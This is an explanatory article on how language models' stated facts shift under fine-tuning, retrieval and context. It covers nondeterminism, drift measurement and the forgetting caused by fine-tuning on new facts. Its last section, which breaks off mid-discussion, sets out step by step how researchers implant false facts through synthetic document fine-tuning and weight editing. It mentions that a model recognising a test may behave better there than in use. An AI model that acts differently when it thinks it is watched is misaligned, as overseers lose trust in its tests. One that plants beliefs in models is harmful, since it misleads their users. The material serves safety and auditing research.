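# How stable are an AI model's stated facts, citations and self-descriptions under fine-tuning, retrieval and changes of context?

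## Where a model's statements come from and how a change in them is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Companies use these models in chatbots, search assistants and other software, and people read the output as information. The output includes stated facts, which are claims about the world that a model makes in answer to a question, whether or not they are true. Many stated facts come with a citation, which is a reference or web address given as the source. Models also produce self-descriptions, or self-reports, about their identity, behaviour, confidence or internal state.

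A model composes each stated fact, citation or self-description afresh rather than repeating a fixed sentence. Its answer can change after a developer trains it further, when a search system adds documents to its input, or when the conversation takes a different turn. The answer can also vary when nothing has changed. Anyone who claims that a model has become less reliable, or has stayed the same, therefore has to separate the effect of a change from this variation.

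### What an answer draws on

A model's statements come from its weights and its context. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in most current models, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. What a model can state from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge. The context is all the text the model has available when it answers. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, followed by the conversation and any documents and tool results. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. These documents may disagree with the model's parametric knowledge, for example when a model trained before an election is given a news page published after it. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

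From weights and context the model computes a score z for every token (a word or a piece of one), and software then draws the next token at random. The usual rule, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) give it in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, assigns token i the probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play and that at T = 1 their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to about 0.99; at T = 2 it falls to 0.75. The chosen token joins the context and the procedure repeats until the answer is complete, so one early draw can send the rest of an answer down another path.

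Let p_θ(y | x, c) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x in context c. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new examples, changes θ but not c. Its effects persist in every later conversation, sometimes even those on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning is also one way researchers produce an implanted fact, a claim, usually false, that they train a model to treat as true. Retrieval adds documents to c but doesn't change θ, and its effect ends once the documents, and whatever the model wrote from them, drop out of the context. A new system prompt or a longer conversation also changes only c.

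A model's self-descriptions come from the same sources as its other statements. It may give a certain name because the system prompt or its training examples contained that name. Introspection would require the model to describe itself by accessing its own states, rather than by inferring the description from general knowledge or visible text. A reader cannot tell from the wording of a single answer which of these produced it.

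Users seldom control all of this. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, distillation, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), new system prompts and further reinforcement learning among the ways a deployed model can change, and a provider can make any of these changes without changing the model's name. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 commercial access points every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. The operator of a search product can also update its index or ranking method overnight.

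### Variation when nothing has changed

Run-to-run variation means differences between answers to the same input from the same unchanged system. Most of it comes from the random draw. Setting the temperature to zero removes that source by making the software always take the most probable token, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

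The cause lies in the server, which processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model outputs. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but generation was slower (42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model). Fixing the seed of the random number generator would not have been enough, because a seed controls the sampling but does not affect the server's arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

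*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. The answers at risk are therefore mainly those for which the model's probability was already split between alternatives. The problem is worse for models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different argument, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports.

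The Feynman texts also show why the symbol y must be defined carefully. The two birthplaces are compatible because Queens is part of New York City, but a program that compares strings would count them as a disagreement. Someone has to decide before counting which texts give the same answer.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran the same queries through fourteen models twice, and the scored result differed between runs in 221 of 4,116 cases (5.37%). The rate varied widely between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changed results, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, about 11% of its queries. These figures assume that no provider altered anything between the two runs. In AI search, results vary far more between repeats. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) found that the sources cited differed about as much between repeats within 24 hours as between one day and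 the next. Without the same-day repeats, the daily differences would have looked like the effect of a changing index.

### Accuracy, stability and two properties of citations

Suppose a model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. Its answer is accurate if it says 1932, and stable if it gives the same answer each time it is asked. If it gives 1923, the year construction began, in ten runs out of ten, the answer is perfectly stable and wrong. Persistent errors like this are common in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ten times each, and the model answered 906 of them incorrectly every time, though not necessarily with the same wrong option.

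If the model answers 1932 but links to a page that gives the bridge's height and not its opening date, the claim is accurate but lacks citation support, which is whether the cited source states what the model cites it for. A fabricated citation is a reference or web address for which no real source exists, so it cannot support any claim. Citation faithfulness is whether the model used the cited source to produce the claim, rather than attaching it afterwards. For example, a model might produce 1932 from its weights and then add a link to a page that happens to contain the date. The page supports the claim, but the model would have given the same answer if the page had contained a different year.

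A model is sometimes right to change its answer. For example, it may name a city's former mayor, then name the new one after reading a report of the election. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests in which a user objects to an answer, because a single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. A measurement of change can show how much answers changed, but whether they should have changed depends on the evidence the model received.

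### Drift as a difference between two distributions

An unchanged system gives varying answers, so comparing one old answer with one new answer shows little about whether the system has changed. The comparison should cover the whole distribution of answers y to a prompt x, written p(y | x), before and after. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a shift caused by a context c as the move from p(y | x, no context) to p(y | x, c). Chauvin and colleagues apply the same idea to a model behind an interface, which counts as unchanged if the two distributions are equal for every prompt. Drift is therefore a change in the distribution of a model's answers, beyond run-to-run variation, after training, retrieval or context has changed.

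A convenient measure of drift in a model's answers is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' probabilities before and after a change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and fine-tuning lowers the model's probability of giving answer A from 0.9 to 0.7. The probability of answer B then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, a drift of 20 percentage points.

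The flip rate is the share of cases in which two runs give different answers. If the original model answers A 90% of the time and B otherwise, two of its runs differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If the new model answers A 70% of the time, an old run and a new run differ with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%. This flip rate overstates the 20-point drift. It also doesn't prove that drift occurred, because two runs of an unchanged model that answers A 78% of the time also differ about 34% of the time.

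Subtracting the old model's 18% leaves 16, which is still not 20. The reason is that the new model has a baseline of its own, and a higher one: 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. It disagrees with itself more often than it disagrees with its predecessor. The average of the two baselines is 30%, and the flip rate exceeds that average by 4 points, which is 0.2 squared. This is no accident. If p and q are the probabilities of A before and after, then

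p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

so with two possible answers the size of the drift is the square root of the excess over the average baseline. To recover it from flip rates one must know how often the old model disagrees with itself and how often the new one does.

Comparing single runs is still unreliable at temperature zero. In this example, it would miss the drift entirely, because A remains the more probable answer at 0.7. It would also register a slight move from 0.51 to 0.49 as a reversed answer. Cacioli measured both errors when comparing Llama 3 with its successor, Llama 3.1. Of the 425 questions on which ten runs per model showed a reliable change, single runs at temperature zero missed 179, or 42%. Of the 329 questions that the single runs flagged, 83 showed no reliable change. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Cacioli's criterion for a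 reliable change is loose. The ten-run comparison found 321 improved questions, but when the version labels were randomly shuffled, the 95th percentile was still 229.

Other papers define "flip" and "drift" differently, so their figures can't be compared directly with those here. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals and found that the flip rate almost equalled the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. This does not contradict the 34% above, because Felicio counts changes in the most probable token, with no random draw, and averages over many positions in a text, whereas the two-answer case concerns sampled answers to one question. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measures drift as a model's divergence from a second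 model, GPT-4.1, at each turn of a conversation, so a model can score high from the first turn without having changed.

### Net and gross change

Unlike flip rates, accuracy scores make change look smaller than it is. If a model answers 1,000 questions before and after an update, and 60 right answers become wrong while 50 wrong answers become right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point. That is the net change. The gross change, often called churn, is 110 answers, or 11%. Even 11% may be too low, because it leaves out wrong answers that were replaced by different wrong answers.

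Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, described this pattern in compressed models, which are shrunk to save memory and computation. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals from published evaluation records. The median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points and the median churn was 12 points. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. The same method works when only the prompt changes. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks recoveries and regressions across successive revisions of a prompt.

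But churn, like flips, has to be compared with the rate for an unchanged model. DeepSeek V4 Flash flips on about 11% of queries, so it would produce roughly 110 changed results in 1,000 without any update. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) accounted for this variation in three commercial models by asking each of 900 questions 50 times per model. They counted a question as changed only if the difference passed a significance test and the success rate moved by at least 20 points. All nine comparisons showed both gains and losses. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics, doing reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2 points lower than GPT-5.4 on following instructions, although it did reliably better on 10.7% of the prompts.

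Nor does the lack of a detectable net change establish that two versions are equivalent. In the example of 60 losses and 50 gains, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about four times in ten, so a paired test finds no evidence of a decline. But 1,000 questions are too few to show that accuracy has held to within two points either way. Singh gives the number required as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

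where d is the share of questions whose result differs and m is the tolerated margin. The two constants stand for a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it when the true difference is zero. With d = 0.11 and m = 0.02 the answer is about 1,700 questions.

### The minimum design

Both versions need repeated runs, because the calculation uses both baselines. For a single question whose probability moves from 0.9 to 0.7, ten runs per version leave a standard error of about 17 points on the difference, nearly as large as the drift. Fifty runs per version bring it below 8. An average over hundreds of questions needs fewer runs per question, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. Xu and Wu checked their procedure by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and repeating the whole classification; in at least 95% of the shuffles, it flagged no question as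 changed. However, they queried the three models one after another over two weeks, so a server change between phases would have looked like a difference between models. Alternating old and new runs avoids this problem when both versions are still available.

Both versions of the model should be asked the same questions. Questions vary widely in difficulty, and comparing the results question by question removes that variation. Across Singh's collection, treating the two sets of results as independent would have required about four times as many questions for the same certainty. Singh also found leaderboard comparisons in which the original and the compressed model had no questions in common, which nobody could have seen from the published scores.

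A distribution p(y | x) is specific to the exact wording x, so a shift under one phrasing may be absent under another. Asking each question in several wordings guards against mistaking a quirk of phrasing for a change in what the model states. The effect of rewording also needs a baseline, which is how often answers differ when the same prompt is repeated. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) made this comparison for reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. Reordering changed answers clearly more often than repetition only for the model gpt-6-luna.

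Everything else should stay fixed: the system prompt, the documents, the scoring rule, the temperature and, where the tester runs the model, the hardware and batch size. Sometimes the provider doesn't let testers set the temperature. This is true of the three models in Xu and Wu's study, so the only way to see the distribution of their answers is to run the same prompt repeatedly. The scoring rule can change results substantially. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, measured accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output. In Xu and Wu's data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict scoring, but 0.04 points below it under a version that allowed differences in format.

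The record of a test also needs a date, because the system behind a model's name can change. To isolate the effect of retrieval, a tester also needs to save the retrieved documents and supply the same ones again. With a live search, a new answer may come from a new page, a new ranking or a new model, and the tester can't tell which from the answer alone.

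## How fine-tuning on new facts damages facts the model already knew

Companies fine-tune models to add information missing from the original training, such as a product's current specifications or a new medical guideline. A model fine-tuned on new facts can start to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, even when those questions are unrelated to the new facts. Researchers had suspected this for some years before *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested it under controlled conditions.

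In one study, researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions and answers, such as "Where is Paris located?" and "France". The training sets were the same size but contained different shares of facts new to the model. When half the facts were new, accuracy on a separate set of questions was 43.0% at the best point in training and 38.8% after 50 epochs (passes through the training examples), by which time the model had learned every example. When all the facts were new, accuracy on the questions the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the best point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

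A straight line describes the relationship fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and u is the same share for new examples. Learning a new fact lowers accuracy by about as much as practising a known one raises it. The coefficients had the same signs for kinds of question that never appeared in training, but were smaller (3.2 and −3.0). So learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founder of an organisation.

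### Establishing what a model knows

An experiment like this must first establish which facts the model knows before training. One correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows a fact, because answers vary with the prompt and with random sampling. Gekhman and colleagues therefore devised SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which tests each question with ten different prompts. Each prompt begins with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and their answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5.

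A fact is HighlyKnown if the model's most probable answer is correct under all ten prompts, and MaybeKnown if it is correct under only some of them. It is WeaklyKnown if the most probable answer is never correct but at least one of the 160 sampled answers is. If the model never gives the correct answer, the fact is Unknown. The Unknown label seems mostly right, since no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

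Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used SLiCK, with 20 prompts per question, to separate learning the task from learning facts. They discarded the two middle categories and formed three sets of questions:

- 8,000 HighlyKnown facts for training. The model can already state these, so they teach it only the format of the task.
- 8,000 Unknown facts for training. Accuracy on these shows how much new information the model has absorbed.
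- HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Accuracy on these shows how much of the old knowledge the model can still state.

Gains can hardly mask losses on the held-out set, because the model answered all of its questions reliably before training.

### The course of training

Kaplan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. In the first one or two epochs the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. The decline levelled off once the model had learned nearly all the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out of the training set, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the loss.

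Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on held-out MaybeKnown facts. But the model answered about 15–17% of WeaklyKnown facts correctly before training, about 14% after training that included new facts, and only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Leaving new facts out of training therefore doesn't protect everything the model knew. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only well-known facts makes faint ones harder to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues had seen something similar in PaLM 2-S, which scored higher overall after training on MaybeKnown facts (43.6%) than after training on HighlyKnown ones (40.5%).

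A model that answers wrongly after training may still store the fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it, a possibility that Kaplan and colleagues leave open.

### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. One is that the model learns to guess, because fine-tuning rewards it for answering every question, including those it has no basis for answering. Gekhman and colleagues had favoured this explanation because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. If it is right, fine-tuning on unknown facts should do similar harm whatever names the facts contain.

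Another explanation is limited capacity, meaning that new facts displace old ones when the model has little room left. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts, again regardless of the names. The third explanation is interference. A model represents similar names by similar internal vectors, so a change made for one name also alters the answers for similar names. New names that resemble old ones should then cause most of the damage.

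To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had name-like labels built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every condition. Training on a million name-like places lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, whereas random identifiers lowered it by at most about 4 points at any scale.

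Invented names that partly resembled real place names did intermediate damage. The researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones, which gave four levels of resemblance at 10,000 facts each. Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how similar the model's internal vectors for each group were to those for real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. From random identifiers to fully name-like places, the similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, and the loss of held-out accuracy rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. Changing the countries given as answers had little effect. With a million facts, training on name-like places lowered held-out accuracy by 38 to 41 points whether the countries were real, invented or random strings.

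A simple capacity limit does not easily explain why learning a million arbitrary facts does almost no harm. The evidence against a guessing habit is less conclusive. A model might learn to guess only for strings that begin with "Loc_", and a guessing habit that spreads more to similar strings would produce the same ranking of the four groups. Kaplan and colleagues found better evidence for interference by measuring how far the model's vectors for the held-out names moved during training (one minus the cosine similarity). The vectors moved by about 11% when the model learned name-like places and about 5% when it learned random identifiers.

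A simplified model of memory shows why resemblance should matter. Let k_x be the vector that represents a subject x, such as Milan, and u_y the vector for an answer y, such as Italy. Suppose that the network stores its facts as a matrix W, the sum of the products u_y k_xᵀ over all the pairs it has learned. Its score for answer y to a question about x is then u_yᵀ W k_x. A training step of size η on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

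η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan, and the model gets Milan wrong once Greece overtakes Italy. Over M new facts the disturbance grows roughly with the square root of M times the mean squared overlap. Facts with a small lead over the next-best answer go first, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts.

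The formula ranks the four groups correctly at 10,000 facts but is less accurate when comparing groups of different sizes. With the similarities above, a million random identifiers have a total squared overlap of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, while the total for 10,000 name-like places cannot exceed 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with about 10 for the name-like places. The raw similarities may include features common to all names and so overstate the overlap that causes damage. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative.

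### Attention to the name in the question

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, measured how much of a language model's attention fell on the name as it began to answer a question such as "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", where the answer depends on the name. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to weight the earlier tokens as it computes the next one.

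In one study, researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of them, reserving half of those for testing, and kept the other 1,000 people unknown. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. Accuracy on birth years was 54.9% when the birth-year questions concerned known people and 25.2% when they concerned unknown people. This gap includes the effect of missing practice as well as damage, because only the first model had been fine-tuned to retrieve known birth years. Accuracy on real-world questions was also lower when one attribute was unknown, at between 14.3% and 17.9%, compared with 19.9% when all the training facts were known.

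As the share of unknown facts rose, attention to the name declined along with accuracy. Less attention to the name leaves more for the surrounding words. Consistent with this, training on unknown facts reduced performance by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (such as whether a birth year is even, when the training question was whether it is odd), but by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. In the invented-places experiment, the questions differed only in the names. The two results are compatible, and in both the damage spread to questions that resembled the training questions.

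Dang and colleagues also tested whether the shift in attention causes the errors by adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. Accuracy improved on the attribute with unknown facts and on real-world questions. But attention to the name declined further on the real-world questions, so weaker attention to the name cannot fully explain the errors. The researchers attribute this decline to the penalty, which also blocks the useful increase in attention that comes from training on known facts.

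### Training without the new facts

If the task doesn't require the new facts, the easiest way to avoid most of the harm is to stop training before the model learns them. Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, before it had learned most of the unknown facts, and removing them all from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point.

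They also replaced the training answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know". At its best point in training, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43.0% without relabelling, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. With relabelling, training past that point didn't reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered.

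The order of the training examples also affects the damage. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, followed by a small batch of known ones. When the known facts were 20% of the training data, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. The late batch helped even with attributes it did not cover, so it did more than refresh particular facts.

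Another option is to freeze part of the network. These models alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each token position separately, and earlier research has linked them to storing facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and kept a held-out accuracy of 0.931, compared with 0.780 for standard fine-tuning, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as updating the whole network.

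It isn't clear how well this works on larger models. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting. In the results they refer to, training the whole block works slightly better than training any single part of it.

### Learning new facts with self-distillation

Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts while penalising changes in its other predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the format. They save a frozen copy, called the teacher, and continue training the model, now called the student, on known and new facts together. The student minimises

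L = L_task + λ · L_distill

The first term is the usual training loss, which is low when the student gives a high probability to the correct next token. The second measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much that counts. For a single training example it is

L_distill = (τ² / n) Σ_j KL(softmax(z_teacher,j / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student,j / τ))

and the training procedure averages this over the examples in a batch. The z's are the scores that each model gives to the possible tokens at position j. Softmax turns them into probabilities by the temperature formula for sampling, with τ in place of T. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the student gives less probability to tokens the teacher considers likely. The sum runs over the n token positions in the example, and the factor τ² offsets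 the effect of the temperature on the strength of the training signal. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

The penalty uses only the fine-tuning examples, so it needs neither the original training data nor a list of facts to protect. It cut the drop in held-out accuracy from about 15 points to about 2, and the fine-tuned model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. A larger penalty weight λ protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

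| What Kaplan and colleagues trained | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, standard fine-tuning | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA, rank 64) | 0.948 | 0.834 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 0.934 | 0.908 |
| Attention layers only | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 0.958 |

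Methods that restrict how far the weights move reduced forgetting much less. Penalizing the weights' distance from the saved copy gave a held-out accuracy of 0.809, and a more selective version that protects the weights most important for known facts gave 0.826. Forgetting seems to depend on which predictions change. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying the distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position limited forgetting to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as standard fine-tuning. With self-distillation, the internal vectors for held-out names also moved by only about 5%, as they did when the model learned random identifiers.

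### Ordinary instruction data

Because most fine-tuning data doesn't consist of isolated facts, Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They tested it on 229 held-out facts that it had known well.

Standard fine-tuning ended at an accuracy of 0.795, which is 7.4 points below the peak of 0.869 but only 2.6 points below the model's accuracy before training. Self-distillation ended 1.7 points below the peak and 3.1 points above its starting point, and attention-only training ended 0.9 points below and 4.3 points above.

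Measuring from the peak makes the damage look larger, because the peak is the highest value from any epoch of the three runs and probably includes some luck. A loss of 2.6 points is about six of the 229 answers, which is within sampling error. The final gap between standard fine-tuning and attention-only training is about 15 answers, which is better evidence that the remedies help. Neither remedy clearly harmed the quality of the model's responses. A judge model rated them above reference answers 50.5% of the time after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, but scores for the same untrained model varied by two points between evaluations.

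### Larger models and commercial services

Kaplan and colleagues tested only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that answer without a long chain of reasoning. In the two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training on new facts lowered held-out accuracy by 11 to 12 points compared with training only on known facts. Self-distillation again prevented most of the loss.

Dang and colleagues repeated their main comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, and the effect persisted. Making one attribute entirely unknown lowered accuracy on that attribute by 74% in relative terms, and on real-world questions by about 10%, though the second figure varied widely with the attribute. The size of the effect is harder to compare with the small models' results because the researchers trained the large model at a lower learning rate and for only one epoch.

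Losses look milder in the training developers actually carry out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Forgetting after instruction tuning was low to moderate and tended to be lower in larger models, but higher for questions about culture and general knowledge. Reasoning models trained directly from base models, including the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, showed a similar pattern, with large losses on culture.

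These figures don't isolate the effect of new facts, because each stage of training changed many things at once. Some of the losses may not involve facts. For example, one model specialised for programming answered a question about a US president and then continued with code, which made its answer hard to extract. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers at temperature 0.6, which adds run-to-run variation that the correction for guessing doesn't fully remove.

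Customers who fine-tune a commercial model usually see neither its weights nor the training method. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach new facts to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The OpenAI models could repeat nearly all the news facts they had trained on, and answered 73% of rephrased news questions correctly on average. The Gemini models learned almost nothing. One OpenAI model learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees, then gave the same figure for the same date in 2030, a question it should have declined to answer. This error resembles those that spread through similar wording in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues tested how well the models learned new facts but not whether they kept old ones, so the study does not show how much existing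 knowledge a customer loses by fine-tuning.

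## Training a model to assert a false fact

Safety researchers sometimes implant a false fact in a model so that it treats a safety test as real, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Other researchers implant false facts to build models with a known flaw and see whether auditing methods can find it, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. In all these cases, the model has to use the false claim wherever it is relevant, rather than just repeat it, and keep to it when someone objects.

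*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways to make a model assert a false fact: putting the fact in the prompt, editing the weights where the model stores it, and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on many generated documents that presuppose the fact. The paper used 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and most experiments implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

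### Prompting and weight editing

For the prompting method, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. The model still has the true fact stored in its weights.

Weight editing alters the stored association directly. In the simplified memory described earlier, a matrix W turns the vector k for a subject into an answer. To replace that answer with a new one, v, an editor adds a change Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k = v. The smallest change that achieves this is

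Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For another subject with vector h, the same edit shifts the output by (v − Wk) × (kᵀh)/(kᵀk), so it disturbs subjects whose vectors overlap with k. AlphaEdit, the method Slocum and colleagues used, reduces this side effect by restricting Δ to directions that a sample of other facts does not use.

Editing suits short claims such as "The capital of France is Rome", but the implanted facts were longer stories, which the researchers had to split into single sentences. One story was that Kansas voters passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when they actually rejected it. A sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too vague for the model to connect with the rest of the story. Adding the state, year and subject makes the sentence clear, but also mixes that information into the vector the edit uses as k. Writing more versions of each sentence did not consistently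 help.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning, step by step

1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. It also settles awkward consequences, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year.
2. A language model lists types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), proposes specific documents of each type and writes them. It then criticises and revises each one.
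3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tune a chat model to predict this text, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

If a document has tokens x_1 to x_n and the marker takes up the first m, the training loss is

L = − Σ_{t=m+1}^{n} log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The model receives the marker as input but does not learn to produce it. Without the marker and the web pages, SDF models often brought up the implanted subject where it was irrelevant. For example, a model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval could mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The two precautions made this much rarer but did not eliminate it.

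The documents average about 500 tokens each, which comes to 20 million tokens and roughly $80 per fact. Models usually began to assert the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for questions that required related reasoning.

The documents' apparent credibility had little effect on the training, which worked equally well whether they referred to well-known institutions, invented ones or none. A notice at the top of each document stating that the content was false weakened the effect only for the least plausible facts. The original model could recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, yet training on them still changed its answers.

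In one variant that did prevent implantation, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the false facts. They suggest that this training changed how the model played a role but not its ordinary answers.

### Use in related reasoning

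Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measure whether the model uses the fact in related reasoning, whether it keeps asserting the fact when challenged, and how it represents the fact internally. A fact's depth can differ across these three measures.

The first axis concerns consequences that the training text need not mention. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained on the discovery of a new planet in 2025, which might then rate it more likely that astronomy textbooks will be updated in 2026. Slocum and colleagues used three tests. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The fact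 affects the maintenance estimate only through several steps, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear responses.

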